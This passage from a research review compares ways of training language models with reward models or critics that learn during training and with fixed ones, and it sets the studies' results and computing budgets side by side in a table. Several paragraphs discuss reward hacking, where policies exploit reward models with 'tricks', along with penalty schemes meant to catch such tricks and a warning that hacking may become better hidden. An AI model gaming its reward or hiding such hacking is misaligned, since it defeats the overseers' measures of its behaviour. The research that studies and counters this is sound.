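Hong and colleagues report that this method beats both the rule-based checker and a fixed reward model. In their abstract, they report a gain of 0.54 percent in average accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct but don't name the baseline. The method depends on an answer key, so it can't supply new training pairs for essays or stories.

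*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model at each step without such a key, using the group of answers that the policy has just written. This self-supervised training adapts the reward model to the policy's current answers, but it is hard to see how it could correct an error that the reward model makes consistently.

Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and add penalties on top of it. A second language model reads the policy's recent answers, focusing on those that training is reinforcing, and writes criteria for penalizing any new tricks it finds. A judge model then checks later answers against these criteria. The search for tricks runs in the background without delaying training, and each new set of penalties takes effect with the next batch of answers. As with EvoRS, this works only for tricks that the models can recognize. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large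 Models* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that an evaluator and a policy updated together may settle on a form of hacking that is merely better hidden.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the main comparisons. In the results column, the figure for the version that learns or retrains comes before the figure for the fixed one.

| Study | Task and policy size | Outside information | Fixed alternative | Result | Equal computing time? |
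|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAC* | Biographies, 8B | Wikipedia lookups | ArmoRM | FactScore 0.889 and 0.723 | No, and ArmoRM has no lookups |
| *RLAC* | Code, 7B | Reference solutions | AceCoder-RM | Average 56.6 and 55.3 | No, 2,000 problems against 22,000 |
| *RLAC* | Biographies, 4B | Wikipedia lookups | Same critic, frozen | FactScore 0.817 and 0.825, correct facts 21.6 and 17.8 | Nearly, except for the critic's updates |
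| *RLAC* | Code, 7B | Reference solutions | Same critic, frozen | HumanEval 93.3 and 92.1 | Nearly, except for the critic's updates |
| *Code-A1* | Code, 1.5B | Correct solutions | Tests from a trained critic | Average 56.95 and 56.75 | No, fixed tests need no critic |
| Chi and colleagues | Chat, 3B to 14B | Teacher's answers | Discriminator frozen after training | Stable for thousands of steps, exploited after about 300 | Roughly |
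| Wiliński and colleagues | Chat, 3B | GPT-5.1's answers | Frozen discriminator | Win rate 85.8% and 58.1% | Nearly, refitting is cheap |
| Chen and colleagues | Chat, 3B to 8B | Teacher's answers | DPO on fixed pairs | GAD 0.9 points behind SODA | No, GAD took ten times as long |
| Li and colleagues | Writing and roleplay, 4B | Judge model and GPT-5.4's edits | Final scoring system, fixed from the start | Writing 57.0 and 56.3, roleplay 65.7 and 60.6 | No, same number of answers but extra work by the agent |
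| Wolf and colleagues | Instructions, 410M | Simulated preferences | Reward model from the first round | Gold score positive and negative at high KL divergence | No, four rounds against one |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Instructions, 8B | Second reward model | Ordinary reward model | Two to three times as many steps before decline | No, 672 hours against 224 |
| Hong and colleagues | Mathematics, 1.5B | Answer key | Fixed reward model or rule-based checker | Gain of 0.54% over an unnamed baseline | No, extra updates and rewritten solutions |

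Freezing a critic reduced measured accuracy only slightly where a tool checked its claims, as in *RLAC* and *Code-A1*. The loss was far larger where the reward was only resemblance to a teacher. This is what one would expect if the outside check, rather than the critic, keeps the reward reliable. The writing results of Li and colleagues fit this explanation less well, since a fixed scoring system lost only 0.7 points there with no outside check.

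Few of the comparisons use equal computing time, and where they don't, the learning critic usually gets more. A trainer could instead spend the extra time on a larger fixed reward model or on more preference data. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models let policies improve further before declining, and Wolf and colleagues got better results with 160 million parameters than with 70 million. The fixed reward model doesn't get this advantage in any of the comparisons in the table, so part of the gain attributed to learning may come from the larger computing budget.
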